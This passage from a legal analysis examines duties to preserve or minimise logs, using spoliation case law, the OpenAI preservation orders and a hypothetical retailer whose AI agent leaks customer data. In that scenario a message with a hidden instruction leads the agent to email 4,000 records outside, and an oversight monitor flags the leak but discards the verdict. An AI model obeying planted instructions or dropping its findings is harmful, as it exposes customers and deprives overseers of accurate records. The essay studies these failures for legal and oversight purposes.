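That sentence answers the question clearly, but it has limited authority. The decision is non-precedential, so it doesn't bind later Arizona courts, and the court had other reasons for the same result. An expert and the camera system's files indicated that nobody had deleted anything. Zupancic had no evidence that anyone intended to deprive him of footage, and Arizona's rule also requires that intent for electronic evidence. He also had other footage and several witnesses. Despite the refusal, he argued to the jury that the missing footage had benefited the deputies, but he lost.

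The opinion contrasts his case with *McMurtry v. Weatherford Hotel* (2013). A hotel's cameras had filmed an intoxicated guest on the night she fell to her death from her window. The hotel wrote a log of her movements, but its system overwrote the video after 14 days. The appeals court held that the loss did harm the claimant, because the log was less helpful than the video. A minimal entry may therefore not replace a fuller recording that the company once had. By the same reasoning, a hotel with no cameras would have been safer from a spoliation claim.

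There are good reasons to limit the duty to preserve evidence to records that already exist. Almost any organisation could have recorded more than it did, and after an accident the missing recording always looks important. Without some limit, a duty to preserve would become a duty to record everything. But this limit doesn't fit the original rationale for the inference very well. An officer who switches off a camera to hide a beating has the same motive as one who deletes the footage afterwards, and a jury could reasonably draw the same conclusion from either act. The limit reduces the burden on honest people, but it also lets some dishonest people avoid the inference.

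### The TorrentSpy case

*Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007) comes closest to treating a failure to record as destruction of evidence. TorrentSpy was a search engine for files used to download films and music over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Film studios sued its operators in 2006 for assisting copyright infringement and wanted to prove that visitors had requested particular files. TorrentSpy had no records of those requests. Its server software included a logging function, but the operators had never used it and had promised visitors not to track them.

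Each request did pass through the servers' random access memory (RAM), the working memory that a computer continually overwrites, and some of the data could stay there for up to six hours. In May 2007 Magistrate Judge Jacqueline Chooljian ordered the operators to start logging the file requested, the date and time, and the visitor's internet address in masked form. Parties don't have to create new documents for their opponents, but Chooljian held that a log of data already in RAM isn't a new document. The law firm Proskauer, in *Discovery Ruling Raises Significant Privacy and eDiscovery Concerns* (2007), identified this holding as the crucial step in her reasoning.

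The operators appealed to the district judge, who upheld the order that August (Cooper, 2007, *Columbia Pictures, Inc. v. Bunnell*). She relied on dictionaries, which define storing to include placing data in a computer's memory, and on notes to the discovery rules, in which the drafters wrote that the rules reach information "stored in any medium". She also relied on an earlier appeals-court decision that copying software into RAM can infringe copyright, reasoning that a copy in RAM that lasts long enough to infringe also lasts long enough to be evidence.

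Two civil-liberties groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), had urged her to overrule the order. They pointed out that nearly everything a digital device does passes through memory. A computer briefly holds every keystroke, even those the user immediately deletes, and a digital telephone system briefly holds each part of every conversation. On the magistrate's reasoning, any of this could count as stored information, and a court could make a company collect it even if the company had promised its users not to.

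Cooper replied that the order imposed no burden on anyone outside the case. It required these defendants to log one kind of data, after a court had weighed the burden on them against the need for the data. She thought the visitors' privacy interest was limited at best, because people who download over BitTorrent already reveal their IP addresses to strangers, and the order masked the addresses anyway. The operators had put their servers in the Netherlands and argued that Dutch law forbade the disclosure. Cooper answered that the Amsterdam ruling they cited restricted only identifying information.

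Cooper's reply only partly answers EFF and CDT, because it limits when a court will order logging but leaves the definition of stored information as broad as the groups feared. The masking is a better answer, at least where it doesn't ruin the data as evidence. Masking the customers' names in the retailer's log, for instance, would remove little that an auditor needs.

The case supports a spoliation claim less strongly than it first appears to. The order applied only to future data, and Chooljian refused to punish the operators for the data they had already failed to keep. *Battering Ram* (2007), a blog post that reproduces part of the order, gives the reasons: precedent was lacking, no preservation request had targeted data held only in RAM, and the operators had violated no preservation order.

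In December 2007, the court entered judgment against TorrentSpy's operators without a trial because of spoliation. According to K&L Gates, in *Terminating Sanctions Warranted for Willful Spoliation of Evidence* (2007), they had deleted or altered forum posts, removed directory headings that named copyrighted works, destroyed users' internet addresses and withheld the identities of moderators. K&L Gates does not list their earlier decision to run without a log among these acts.

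The August ruling's treatment of data sent to an outside company may matter more for AI companies than the debate about RAM. About a month before the magistrate's hearing, the operators had begun routing requests through another company, so the data no longer reached their own servers. Cooper accepted that they still controlled the data because they could switch the routing back at any time. A company that moved its monitor to a vendor's servers shortly before a lawsuit could face the same argument.

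### Short-lived data since 2007

The order alarmed lawyers. e-Discovery Team's *Most Popular Post of All Time (Summer Rerun)* (2007) quotes Ken Withers, of the legal think tank The Sedona Conference, who feared a "tremendous expansion" of what parties would have to produce. When the blog reran the post in 2009, a reader commented that courts had not begun routinely ordering companies to keep such data. The updated post names one decision with the same result, *Arista Records v. Usenet.com* (2009), in which the defendant's lawyers had agreed to produce the short-lived data and then broken that agreement.

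The broad definition has survived, though. The 2017 *Judicature* article describes Rule 37(e) as covering information in any form, as long as someone can obtain it from the medium that holds it. Courts limit the burden mainly by asking what preservation is reasonable and proportionate in each case.

A court faced this question about AI records in the copyright litigation against OpenAI. News publishers complained that OpenAI was deleting logs of ChatGPT's answers. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve all of them, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. That May, in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), she ordered OpenAI to set aside the output logs that it would otherwise delete. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), District Judge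 Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. He thought it permissible to infer that some users would want to delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. The continuing duty ended by agreement that October.

These logs were ordinary stored records, so Wang didn't need the TorrentSpy theory. The July 2026 motion for sanctions against OpenAI also concerns evidence that already existed, which the publishers allege the company hid and destroyed (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, Associated Press). A claimant who can point to deleted data has little reason to argue about data that nobody saved.

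### How legislatures closed the gap for police cameras

Courts were reluctant to treat an unrecorded event as destroyed evidence, so some legislatures changed the rule for the police. Colorado's statute, *C.R.S. Section 24-31-902*, is one of the most detailed. It requires officers to switch on a body or dashboard camera when they answer a call or approach someone to investigate a possible offence. If an officer fails to do so, or tampers with the footage, there is a "permissive inference" that the missing footage would have shown misconduct. A jury may draw that conclusion but doesn't have to. The inference applies in any investigation or legal proceeding except a criminal case against the officer.

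A second rule protects defendants. If prosecutors want to use the officer's account of something the camera should have recorded, the court presumes the account is inadmissible unless they rebut the presumption. Officers who intentionally fail to record also face discipline. Those who did so to conceal wrongdoing lose their police certification for at least a year, and permanently if the incident caused a death or serious injury, unless a later proceeding exonerates them.

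The statute allows some gaps in recording. For example, officers may switch off the camera to avoid recording personal information unrelated to the case, or during a long break in the incident. A malfunction is an excuse only if the officer didn't know about it or couldn't fix it beforehand, and only if the agency's documents show that the officer tested the camera at the start of the shift.

In December 2025, the Colorado Supreme Court explained how the presumption works. An officer had muted his camera while colleagues were chatting, then forgot to unmute it before a motel clerk told him which room a suspect was using. The trial judge barred him from testifying about the conversation and threw out the evidence from the room. In *People v. Havens* (Berkenkotter, 2025), the court reversed that ruling because prosecutors should have had a chance to explain the gap. Berkenkotter also noted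 that the statute didn't require anyone to write a report on why the sound was off. A short note made at the time might have settled the question much sooner.

The Gazette (2025), a Colorado newspaper, reported a case that looks more like automated monitoring. Officer Rickard searched an SUV for "guns, drugs, money and bodies", found none, and labelled the footage a "non-event", which set it to be deleted after 30 days. After the government sold the SUV, the defence argued that the video might have helped to show who had been driving, and the judge accepted that jurors should hear about the inference of misconduct. A higher court reversed a further sanction. A monitor's verdict of "harmless" has much the same effect as Rickard's label when it gives an event a short retention period.

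Gaps in camera footage can be common. In an early camera trial in Phoenix, officers recorded only 13% to 42% of incidents, Charles Katz and colleagues at Arizona State University reported in 2014. Many of the unrecorded incidents probably involved no misconduct, which is a good reason to make an inference of misconduct optional and let the officer explain.

English courts have reached a similar position without a special statute, at least where there is a duty to create the record. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), a seaman's employer had a duty to measure the noise on its ships but never did, so there were no measurements when the case over his hearing loss came to court. The Court of Appeal held that judges should view the employee's evidence benevolently and the employer's critically, and that a defendant whose breach of duty makes proof difficult risks adverse findings.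 On that reasoning, an English court could hold a missing log against a company that was legally required to keep one, but would have much less reason to do so if the company had no such duty.

### When an omission falsifies a record

Criminal law can cover some omissions that spoliation rules do not. 18 U.S.C. § 1519 makes it a federal crime to knowingly destroy, alter, hide or falsify a record, or make a false entry in one, with intent to obstruct a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison.

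The leading example on omissions comes from Shenandoah, Pennsylvania, where a group of teenagers beat Luis Ramirez in July 2008. He died two days later. The police chief, Matthew Nestor, was a friend of one suspect's mother, who was dating an officer on his force. Nestor's July report left out the names of the suspects and his own contacts with the mother. His August report added a falsehood, that he had asked the district attorney to take over the case. A jury convicted him under § 1519, and he received 13 months in prison. (His lieutenant, William Moyer, whose name comes first in the case title, was convicted under a different statute.)

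Nestor argued on appeal that omissions weren't covered, because nobody had proved he had a duty to disclose the missing facts. Aldisert (2012), in *United States v. Moyer*, answered that it "borders on the ridiculous" to suggest that a police chief may leave known suspects out of an official report. He also held that prosecutors needn't prove that the omitted facts were material, or that the defendant had a particular federal investigation in mind. The Sixth Circuit had taken a similar view of omissions a few months earlier, in a case about a jail report that omitted an officer's "sleeper hold" on an inmate.

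A missing log entry is not necessarily a potential crime. Nestor wrote reports, and his omissions made them misleading. The jury could also rely on his false statements, so the case doesn't show what would have happened if he had only left things out. If a company never kept a log, it is much harder to identify a record that it falsified.

Liability under the statute also depends on what a person knew and intended. Prosecutors can't charge a monitor, because it isn't a person, and a sampling rule chosen to save money doesn't suggest an intent to obstruct. But an engineer risks prosecution by telling a monitor to leave customer-data leaks out of a log that the company will show to a federal regulator as complete, because the log is a record and would falsely appear to include every incident.

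### Three versions of the missing email

Here are three ways the retailer could have ended up without an entry for the 10:02 email. In each case, the customers sue in a US federal court and ask for an adverse inference.

**The system never logged such events.** The retailer had installed its oversight software months earlier and left the logging of tool arguments off, which was the default. The customers' best argument, drawn from TorrentSpy, is that the address and the attachment were in the runtime's memory, so the information existed and the retailer let it disappear. But even the TorrentSpy judge declined to punish past losses of that kind. Nobody had complained before 10:02, so the retailer probably had no duty to preserve anything yet, and an old default is poor evidence of intent. This version therefore isn't spoliation, though the customers might persuade a judge to order logging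 from now on, which would help them only if the agent's later behaviour were relevant.

**The retailer switched logging off after complaints.** Suppose several customers complained the previous week that the agent had sent their details to strangers. On Friday a manager turned off the logging of tool arguments, and the leak happened on Monday. A jury would rightly find this suspicious. The customers would say that the retailer could foresee a dispute about exactly this kind of email, that its system had been making the record until Friday, and that its only reason to stop was to avoid having the evidence. They could add that the TorrentSpy court was not deceived by a change of routing made shortly before a hearing.

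The retailer would reply that it deleted nothing. Every entry up to Friday survives, and a duty to preserve evidence doesn't require anyone to keep generating it. *Zupancic* supports this reply, since the deputies who turned off their cameras didn't commit spoliation either. The reply would probably succeed in a court that followed *Zupancic*. A court that accepted the TorrentSpy definition could find that Monday's data was stored, however briefly, and that switching off the log caused its loss. That would go further than TorrentSpy, which involved no penalty for the earlier losses, but the timing makes this the best case for taking that step. If a judge had already ordered the retailer to keep logging, the customers wouldn't need this argument, because disobeying a discovery order is sanctionable on its own.

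The answer could depend on what the complaints said. If customers had complained that the log copied their private messages, switching it off might have been a sincere attempt to respect their wishes, and it would be hard to prove an intent to deprive them of evidence.

**The monitor detected the event but discarded the result.** In this version, logging was on. The monitor processed the email and produced a verdict that customer data had gone to an outside address, then discarded the verdict without writing an entry. As before, earlier complaints had made a lawsuit foreseeable. The case for spoliation is strongest here because the oversight system had produced the information the customers need.

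The retailer could fairly compare the monitor to a security guard who notices something odd and doesn't write it down. Nobody would accuse the guard of destroying evidence. But nobody can copy a guard's memory onto a disk, while the monitor's one-line verdict was already in a form that software could save with almost no effort. So a court could reasonably find that the retailer lost information it should have preserved and that it failed to take reasonable steps. Without the earlier complaints, the claim would fail even if the monitor had clearly identified the leak, because the retailer would have had no duty to preserve the verdict unless the leak itself had already put it on notice of a lawsuit.

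Intent is the harder element. Courts attribute the intentions of employees and agents to a company when they act within the scope of their work, but a language model is neither an employee nor, in the legal sense, an agent. If a manager had instructed the monitor to leave out anything embarrassing, the court would attribute the manager's intent to the company and could allow an adverse inference. If the monitor dropped the entry because it had been instructed to avoid storing personal data, probably nobody intended to deprive the customers of anything. The court could then only cure the prejudice. It might let the jury hear that the monitor had flagged the email, if anyone could still prove it, and bar the retailer from arguing that the email must have been harmless because the log contains no alert.

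## What changes once a lawsuit or investigation is expected?

A company that doesn't expect a dispute may usually delete its logs on schedule, unless a record-keeping law requires it to keep them. Once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, US law requires it to keep evidence relevant to the dispute, including logs that would otherwise expire. Companies usually do this through a litigation hold, an instruction that suspends normal deletion. For a company that runs AI agents, it can be hard to say when this duty starts, because its monitor may detect harm weeks before anyone complains. Many AI logs last only 30 days, so they may expire before a complaint arrives.

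### When the duty begins

The classic statement comes from *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a series of rulings by a federal court in New York. Laura Zubulake, who sold equities at UBS, sued the bank for sex discrimination, and some of the emails and backup tapes she needed had disappeared. In 2003, Judge Shira Scheindlin ruled that a party that reasonably anticipates litigation "must suspend its routine document retention/destruction policy" and put a hold in place. Scheindlin found that UBS's duty began about four months before Zubulake filed her first official charge, because almost everyone who dealt with her at work already thought she might sue. Suspicion among only one or two colleagues would not usually have been enough.

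A court considers whether a reasonable company in the same position would have foreseen a lawsuit, so the duty can apply even if the company itself did not foresee one. *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs*, a guide from the US law firm Kilpatrick, lists the usual triggers, including a complaint, a subpoena in someone else's case, a formal investigation order, and the point when the company knows, or should know, of a potential claim. A formal inquiry by a privacy regulator could therefore start the retailer's duty before any customer sued.

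The rule in England and Wales is similar. According to Lewis Silkin's *The duty to preserve documents* (2026), the duty arises as soon as litigation is "in contemplation", and in the main business courts a company must also take reasonable steps to stop third parties from deleting documents they hold for it. The firm knew of no English case on preserving generative-AI records.

Scheindlin wrote that the duty does not require a company to keep every email and backup tape, only what it knows or should know is relevant. In February 2026, K&L Gates' *Litigation Minute* advised that preserving all of a company's generative-AI data is rarely reasonable or proportional. For the leaked customer file, a proportionate hold would cover the agent's runs involving that file or that outside address, the monitor's verdicts on those runs, and what staff wrote about them. It could leave out thousands of chats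 about late parcels, unless the customers argued that the agent had leaked data in those too.

### Can the monitor's own alert start the duty?

Suppose that a few minutes after the 10:02 email, the retailer's monitor raises an alert that 4,000 customer records were sent to an outside address. Nobody has complained or read the alert. No court appears to have decided whether an automated alert can put a company on notice of a lawsuit.

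The argument that it can is based on the objective test. The retailer installed the monitor to find out about this kind of event, so it seems odd to let the retailer say it didn't know because nobody looked. The closest decision, which Berman describes in *No Sanctions for Breach of Duty to Preserve Video*, concerns a prison's mail. A Nevada prisoner alleged that officers had destroyed his property in a cell search on 2 June 2022. The next day he sent written requests asking the prison to save camera footage for a lawsuit. Such requests took three to ten days to reach the right member of staff, who then needed more time to read them, and by then the cameras had recorded over the footage. The prison argued that it hadn't known about the claim in time.

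In *Hobson v. Harper* (2025), the court rejected that defence. It found the prison's delay unreasonable given how quickly the cameras overwrote their recordings, and held the prison negligent. It imposed no sanction, because the prisoner had asked for footage from places outside his cell, which wasn't relevant to his claims. By the same reasoning, a retailer that deletes logs after 30 days but reviews alerts only every 45 days would have a weak excuse for losing the logs.

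The analogy isn't perfect, though, because the prisoner had written that he would sue. An alert reports an event, and most harmful events never lead to a lawsuit. OpenAI's internal monitor also flagged about 1,000 conversations as moderately severe in five months, or six or seven a day, and a company that issued a legal hold for each would always have dozens in force. A monitor also isn't an employee whose knowledge the law automatically attributes to the company.

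In the Delaware case *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026), the head of a video-game studio set off an automated security alert by downloading large amounts of company data late on 2 June 2025. The operations manager asked him about it the next morning, and he said he was "just backing a few things up". Months later, the download became one of the parent company's main justifications for firing him. Nobody could have predicted the lawsuit from the alert alone. But on the same day, an executive at the parent company warned its chief executive about the risk of a lawsuit, and anyone who knew both facts would have had much more reason to save the evidence.

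How seriously a court takes an alert should depend on how severe the harm is, whether it reached outsiders, and how reliable that type of alert is. A leak of 4,000 people's data leads to lawsuits far more often than a misfiled invoice. Outsiders have no other way to protect the evidence and may not even know it exists. The blocked email at 10:05 hurt nobody and probably wouldn't start the duty by itself, but it becomes relevant evidence once the sent email starts the duty. If only one in 100 alerts of a given type turns out to be a real leak, a reasonable company would investigate the alert but wouldn't yet expect to be sued over it.

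The fairest rule seems to be that a serious alert obliges the company to look into it promptly, and that the duty to preserve begins when a reasonable company would have confirmed the harm. Confirming the harm from the 10:02 email might take a day or two, since anyone who opened the attachment would see customer records. The exact date matters less if the system keeps the full record of any severely flagged run until a person has reviewed it. This takes little storage, though privacy law may limit how long the retailer can keep the data.

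### What a hold must change in an oversight system

A traditional hold is a memo that tells employees not to delete things. It does little for an agent's log, which software deletes without asking anyone. K&L Gates' *Litigation Minute* (2026) made this point in a May issue, warning that vendor or company settings can go on overwriting records after everyone has received the memo. Someone has to change the settings:

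| Part of the system | What happens if nobody acts | What the hold should do |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry timers | Relevant entries disappear on schedule | Suspend deletion for the agent and dates in question |
| Sampling | The sampler drops most runs before storage | Save any relevant runs still in its buffer; exempt later runs that may matter |
| Overwriting | New data replaces old, or compression makes old logs hard to search | Export a searchable copy first |
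| Vendor retention | The model's vendor deletes inputs and outputs on its own schedule | Ask the vendor in writing to suspend deletion, or export the data |
| Agent memory | The agent edits or removes its notes as it works | Take a dated copy before anyone cleans it up |
| Model versions | The vendor retires the model, or engineers rewrite the instructions | Record the exact version and settings of both agent and monitor, and keep their instructions |

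The last two rows have no close equivalent in a hold on email. To find out why the agent sent the file, the retailer may need to run the same model again with the same memory and instructions. If the vendor holds the only copy of the model, the retailer can't preserve it, but it can ask how long that version will stay available and run its tests before the version is withdrawn. If the retailer copies the memory and instructions first, engineers can repair the agent immediately without destroying the evidence of what was wrong with it.

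Somebody also has to check the actual retention settings. The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, had an internal AI tool called ChatExplorer, and the newspaper's lawyers ordered a hold on its logs. According to Kilpatrick, the employee responsible believed the logs were already being kept for one year. The real period was 90 days, and the newspaper lost some of the logs. It then moved the logs to storage with a 360-day limit and copied them to a second store with a ten-year limit. The mistake had no legal consequences because the judge found the logs irrelevant to the case. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Denied Request to Obtain New York Times' AI Tool Logs* (2025) reports that she also thought the request for them disproportionate.

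In *Goldstein v. Denner* (2024), a case about alleged insider trading, a hedge fund's head trader had set his phone to delete text messages after 30 days. The Delaware Court of Chancery noted that he never changed the setting, even after he received a legal hold. It found that the defendants had been at least reckless and imposed sanctions, according to the law firm Sidley. An expiry timer on an agent's log deletes records automatically in the same way.

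The retailer may also be responsible for logs that its vendor holds, if its contract lets it obtain them. Subject to Inquiry, a blog by the law firm McGuireWoods, argues that a company may be responsible if it can in practice ask the vendor to suspend deletion. The blog also notes the counterargument that a business that merely licenses an AI tool is further from the data than a company such as OpenAI, which built its own. The retailer should find out what its contract allows before anything goes wrong, since negotiating a new right may take longer than 30 days.

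### Does a hold require new logging?

The May issue of K&L Gates' guide says that a company expecting litigation should suspend deletion, preserve existing data "or enable logging where necessary". It cites no authority for the advice to enable logging, which goes further than most of the case law. Courts have generally applied the duty to preserve to evidence that already exists. In the TorrentSpy case, the company did not have to enable logging until a court specifically ordered it to.

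Some cases fall between keeping a record and making a new one. If the retailer's system already logs every tool call, a hold should cover relevant entries from next week as well as last week, because the system would write them anyway. Tail sampling is similar, since stopping the sampler from discarding the runs it holds is much like suspending deletion. Head sampling is harder to classify because the system may never collect anything from the runs it leaves out. Recording those runs would mean creating evidence, unless one adopts the broad TorrentSpy view that data in working memory is already stored.

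*The CEO's Chatbot History At Trial* (Levine and Medina, 2026), a law firm's analysis of the Krafton case, advises companies under a legal hold to tell employees to disable "temporary chat" features, which keep a conversation only briefly. Like installing a new logger, this changes what future records will exist, but it is easier to justify because the software already stores the conversations employees create, and the change affects only how long it keeps them.

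A hold by itself probably doesn't require the retailer to start logging tool arguments if it never logged them before. Starting might be wise anyway if the agent is still running and may repeat the leak, because logging would cost little and the customers could otherwise ask a judge to order it. Switching off a log that was already running would be much riskier than not starting one.

### The OpenAI preservation order and its sequel

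The largest dispute over AI records so far arose in the copyright case against OpenAI. The New York Times sued in December 2023, and in January 2024 its lawyers wrote to OpenAI asking it to preserve its models' output, among other things. In January 2025 the newspapers suing OpenAI asked the court to order it to keep logs containing their content. OpenAI answered that it had no existing way to pick out those conversations. That left a choice between keeping all conversations and continuing to delete them.

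Magistrate Judge Ona Wang's order of 13 May 2025 required OpenAI to keep all the logs. Subject to Inquiry reports that the order applied even when a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented" privacy violation, according to Law360's *OpenAI* (2025), but failed to get the order changed. The order applied only to logs from then on, and it didn't require OpenAI to record anything its systems weren't already recording.

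An agreed order in October 2025 ended OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs, with effect from 26 September, but OpenAI still had to keep those it had already set aside. The parties then argued about handing the logs over. The newspapers had asked for a sample of 120 million, and OpenAI had offered 20 million with identifying details removed. When Wang ordered it to produce those 20 million, OpenAI (2025) objected that the disclosure was disproportionate to the needs of the case. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he thought the smaller sample, the removal of identities and an existing protective order gave users' privacy enough weight. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs and postponed a decision on sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New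 York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

In a July 2026 motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI broke the preservation order. They say it kept deleting logs after May 2025 and had to replace more than a million of the 20 million sampled conversations, about 5%, because the originals were gone. They also allege that OpenAI compressed tens of billions of logs after the lawsuit began, which made them unsearchable, and that it had tools to search for the newspapers' content all along. If the last allegation is true, OpenAI could have preserved far less of its users' data and still met its obligations.

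These are one side's claims. In August OpenAI replied that the newspapers had mischaracterised events and based their motion on routine discovery practices, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion yet, though Wang had said at a February hearing that there was "an ongoing issue about how and whether my May 13 order was complied with".

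If an oversight system's log labels each entry with the agent, tool and customers concerned, a company can put a legal hold on only the relevant entries and let the rest expire. Without those labels, it may have to preserve everyone's data, even if only a few people's data is relevant.

### Deleted chats in Krafton and other cases

An executive's conversations with a chatbot were central to the Krafton case. Krafton, a South Korean game company, bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million, plus up to $250 million more if the studio met revenue targets. In 2025, a new game was likely to trigger a large payment, and Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, asked ChatGPT how to avoid it. Krafton followed most of the resulting plan, took control of the studio's publishing account and fired its leaders. In March 2026, Vice Chancellor Lori Will ruled that the firings breached the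 contract and reinstated the studio's chief executive.

Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs. Much of the content survived because he had pasted ChatGPT's answers into messages to colleagues. Levine and Medina report that the studio's former owners moved to compel production of his original queries. Krafton replied that the queries no longer existed and that Kim had created them before the company could reasonably anticipate litigation. The motion ended without a published ruling. The court may still address the deletion in the damages phase, which was pending in June 2026.

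Krafton's answer doesn't settle much. The duty to preserve covers relevant evidence that exists when the duty begins, even if someone created it years earlier, so the important date is when Kim deleted the chats. It would also be hard to argue that Krafton didn't foresee a lawsuit in early June 2025. A colleague had warned Kim on 2 June about "lawsuit and reputation risk", and the ChatGPT plan he circulated soon afterwards included preparing materials for legal defence. The former owners sued on 10 July. If Kim deleted the chats after the warning, Krafton probably had a duty to keep them by then. (The other side may have had a similar problem. One of the fired founders suggested that his colleagues check their company ChatGPT accounts for anything incriminating, and Krafton called this spoliation.)

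Another 2026 case was much simpler, because the deletion followed a court order. In *Miller v. Regions Bank*, before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, the lawyer Gregory Harp had filed a brief with quotations that ChatGPT had made up. Law360's *Ala. Atty Suspended Over 'Atrocious' Bid To Cover Up AI Use* reports that the judge ordered him on 20 April 2026 to hand over information from his ChatGPT account, and that he deleted it three days later. The court drew an adverse inference that the missing history would have shown ChatGPT generating the quotations. Exterro's *Digital Cover-Up Triggers Career-Altering Sanctions for Deleting ChatGPT Account Logs* reports that the court also suspended him from practising before it for six months, and said it was not punishing the mere use of AI.

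Most companies are more likely to lose records through a timer than through a decision as blatant as Harp's. Delaware's courts have been strict about timers too. In the Court of Chancery's *In re World Wrestling Entertainment, Inc. Merger Litigation* (2026), people involved in a merger had used Signal, a messaging app with disappearing messages. *From Signal to ChatGPT* (Stuhlmiller and Guarnera, 2026) explains that they changed their retention settings after receiving litigation holds. The court found that the company's leaders had acted recklessly, and it decided to presume a limited number of facts against two of them (Bloomberg Law, *McMahon, WWE Leaders Sanctioned for Deleting Signal Messages*, 2026). Recklessness is enough for such a sanction in Delaware, whereas the federal rule requires an intent to deprive the other side of the evidence.

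All these AI cases concern people's conversations with chatbots. No court seems to have ruled yet on lost logs of an agent's actions. But judges have so far applied the ordinary rules on electronic evidence to AI records, and they would probably do the same for agents' logs.

### Ninety days at the retailer

Suppose the retailer deletes each log entry after 30 days. On day −15 the agent receives a message containing a hidden instruction. This leads it to leak the file on day 0, and the monitor raises an alert. On day 20 a customer complains that a stranger has her details, and on day 90 a group of customers sues in a US federal court.

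| If the duty began on | Relevant log entries that must survive | Planted message, day −15 | Both emails, day 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0, the alert | From about day −30 onwards | Must survive | Must survive |
| Day 20, the complaint | From about day −10 onwards | Already gone on day 15, no breach | Must survive; due to expire on day 30 |
| Day 90, the lawsuit | From about day 60 onwards | Already gone on day 15, no breach | Already gone on day 30, no breach |

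If the complaint started the duty, the retailer has only ten days to act. If customer service passes the complaint to the lawyers on day 27 and the engineers suspend deletion on day 32, the entries for both emails will have expired two days earlier, and the retailer will have to explain why it needed 12 days. The *Hobson* court was unimpressed by a similar delay. If the model's vendor also deletes after 30 days, the retailer has to reach the vendor within the same ten days.

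Whether the complaint starts the duty depends partly on its wording. A customer who asks why she is getting unfamiliar emails gives much less notice than one who mentions a lawyer. But the retailer also has the alert from day 0, and a reasonable company would connect the complaint to it and realize that 4,000 people were in the same position as the customer who complained. Day 20 is therefore probably the latest defensible date for the duty to begin, and a court could well choose a day or two after the alert.

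A hold that started on day 90 would still have plenty to preserve. The monitor's alert may sit in a separate system with a longer retention period, and the mail server may have a copy of the 10:02 email. If the agent had saved the hidden instruction to its memory, it could still be there. The hold would also cover whatever employees wrote to each other about the alert, which would help show when the company knew.

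The retailer has to choose the date when it starts preserving records, and a judge may decide months later which date was correct. If the retailer waits for the lawsuit and the judge picks day 1, it will have failed to preserve the planted message lost on day 15 and both emails lost on day 30. If the loss harmed the customers' case, the judge could let the jury hear about the alert and the deletions that followed, even if nobody meant to deprive the customers of evidence. On day 0, an engineer could copy the agent's memory and the relevant entries from its last 30 days in an afternoon.

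## When does the law forbid keeping what the monitor saw?

An engineer who copies the agent's memory and a month of log entries on day 0 will probably also copy thousands of customers' names, addresses and complaints. The duty to preserve evidence is a reason to make that copy, but privacy law limits how much of it the retailer may keep and for how long. Other rules forbid most companies from keeping a few kinds of data at all, such as the security code on a payment card.

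### The case for leaving things out

The best reason to omit content from a log is that storing it can repeat the harm the log documents. If the oversight system stores the attachment from the 10:02 email, engineers, a vendor's support staff and perhaps a hacker can open it, and every backup adds another copy.

*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that at least three AI providers showed signs of leaks. Over several months, the security company Dragos had sent about two million test prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained fake login keys for an empty Amazon cloud account, so any use of a key showed which prompt someone had read. A hacker can steal much less from a provider that stores nothing, but could still read prompts as they arrive while inside its systems.

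Stored content also gets used in ways nobody planned. Lawyers can demand it, as the newspapers did with 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and managers can search it for reasons unrelated to safety. People who know this may stop asking an agent about their health or debts.

This is a strong argument against logging the attachment but a weak one against a single line recording that the email was sent, because the people whose privacy is at stake are the ones who most need someone to notice the leak.

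### What the GDPR lets a log contain

The European Union's GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) turns much of that argument into law. Article 5 requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the company's purposes, a principle called data minimisation. It also lets the company keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as those purposes require, a principle called storage limitation.

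Both principles depend on what the log is for. An auditor checking for leaks doesn't need the 4,000 names, so the retailer would struggle to defend a system that copied every attachment by default. But the retailer does need to know who the affected customers are in order to warn them. The data must also be "adequate", so a log with too little in it to serve its purpose fails the test too. Article 5 also requires companies to keep personal data secure and to be able to demonstrate that they comply, which is hard without some record of what their agents did with it.

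Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand erasure of their data on several grounds, including that the company no longer needs it. The company can refuse if it needs the data to comply with a legal obligation under EU or member-state law, or for "the establishment, exercise or defence of legal claims". If the retailer's agent were high-risk, the exception for legal obligations would cover the AI Act's retention period. That exception wouldn't cover a US preservation duty, so for the customers' US lawsuit the retailer would have to rely on the exception for legal claims, whose wording isn't limited to EU or member-state law.

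That exception covers only what the claim requires. After the leak, it would justify keeping the entries for both emails and the message that prompted them. It could hardly justify keeping every customer chat for years in case somebody sues, because the same reasoning would apply to all data and the rule would have no effect. Under Article 18, a customer who needs the data for her own claim can stop its deletion by asking the retailer to hold it in restricted storage after the retailer no longer needs it, though she would first have to know that the data exists.

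Privacy law is a weak excuse for deleting evidence once a company expects a lawsuit. The law firm Troutman describes *Drips Holdings v. Teledrip* (2022), in which a company expecting a trademark lawsuit cut the retention period for its Slack messages from indefinite to seven days, saying it wanted to limit its liability under California's privacy statute. A federal court in Ohio found that the statute didn't require the deletion and that the timing suggested intent, and it ordered the jury to presume that the lost messages were unfavourable to the company. Troutman also lists 16 US states whose privacy laws require data minimisation, so a company in one of them can have a sincere reason for short retention periods, though it will be more believable if it set them before anyone complained.

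### When keeping everything is itself unlawful

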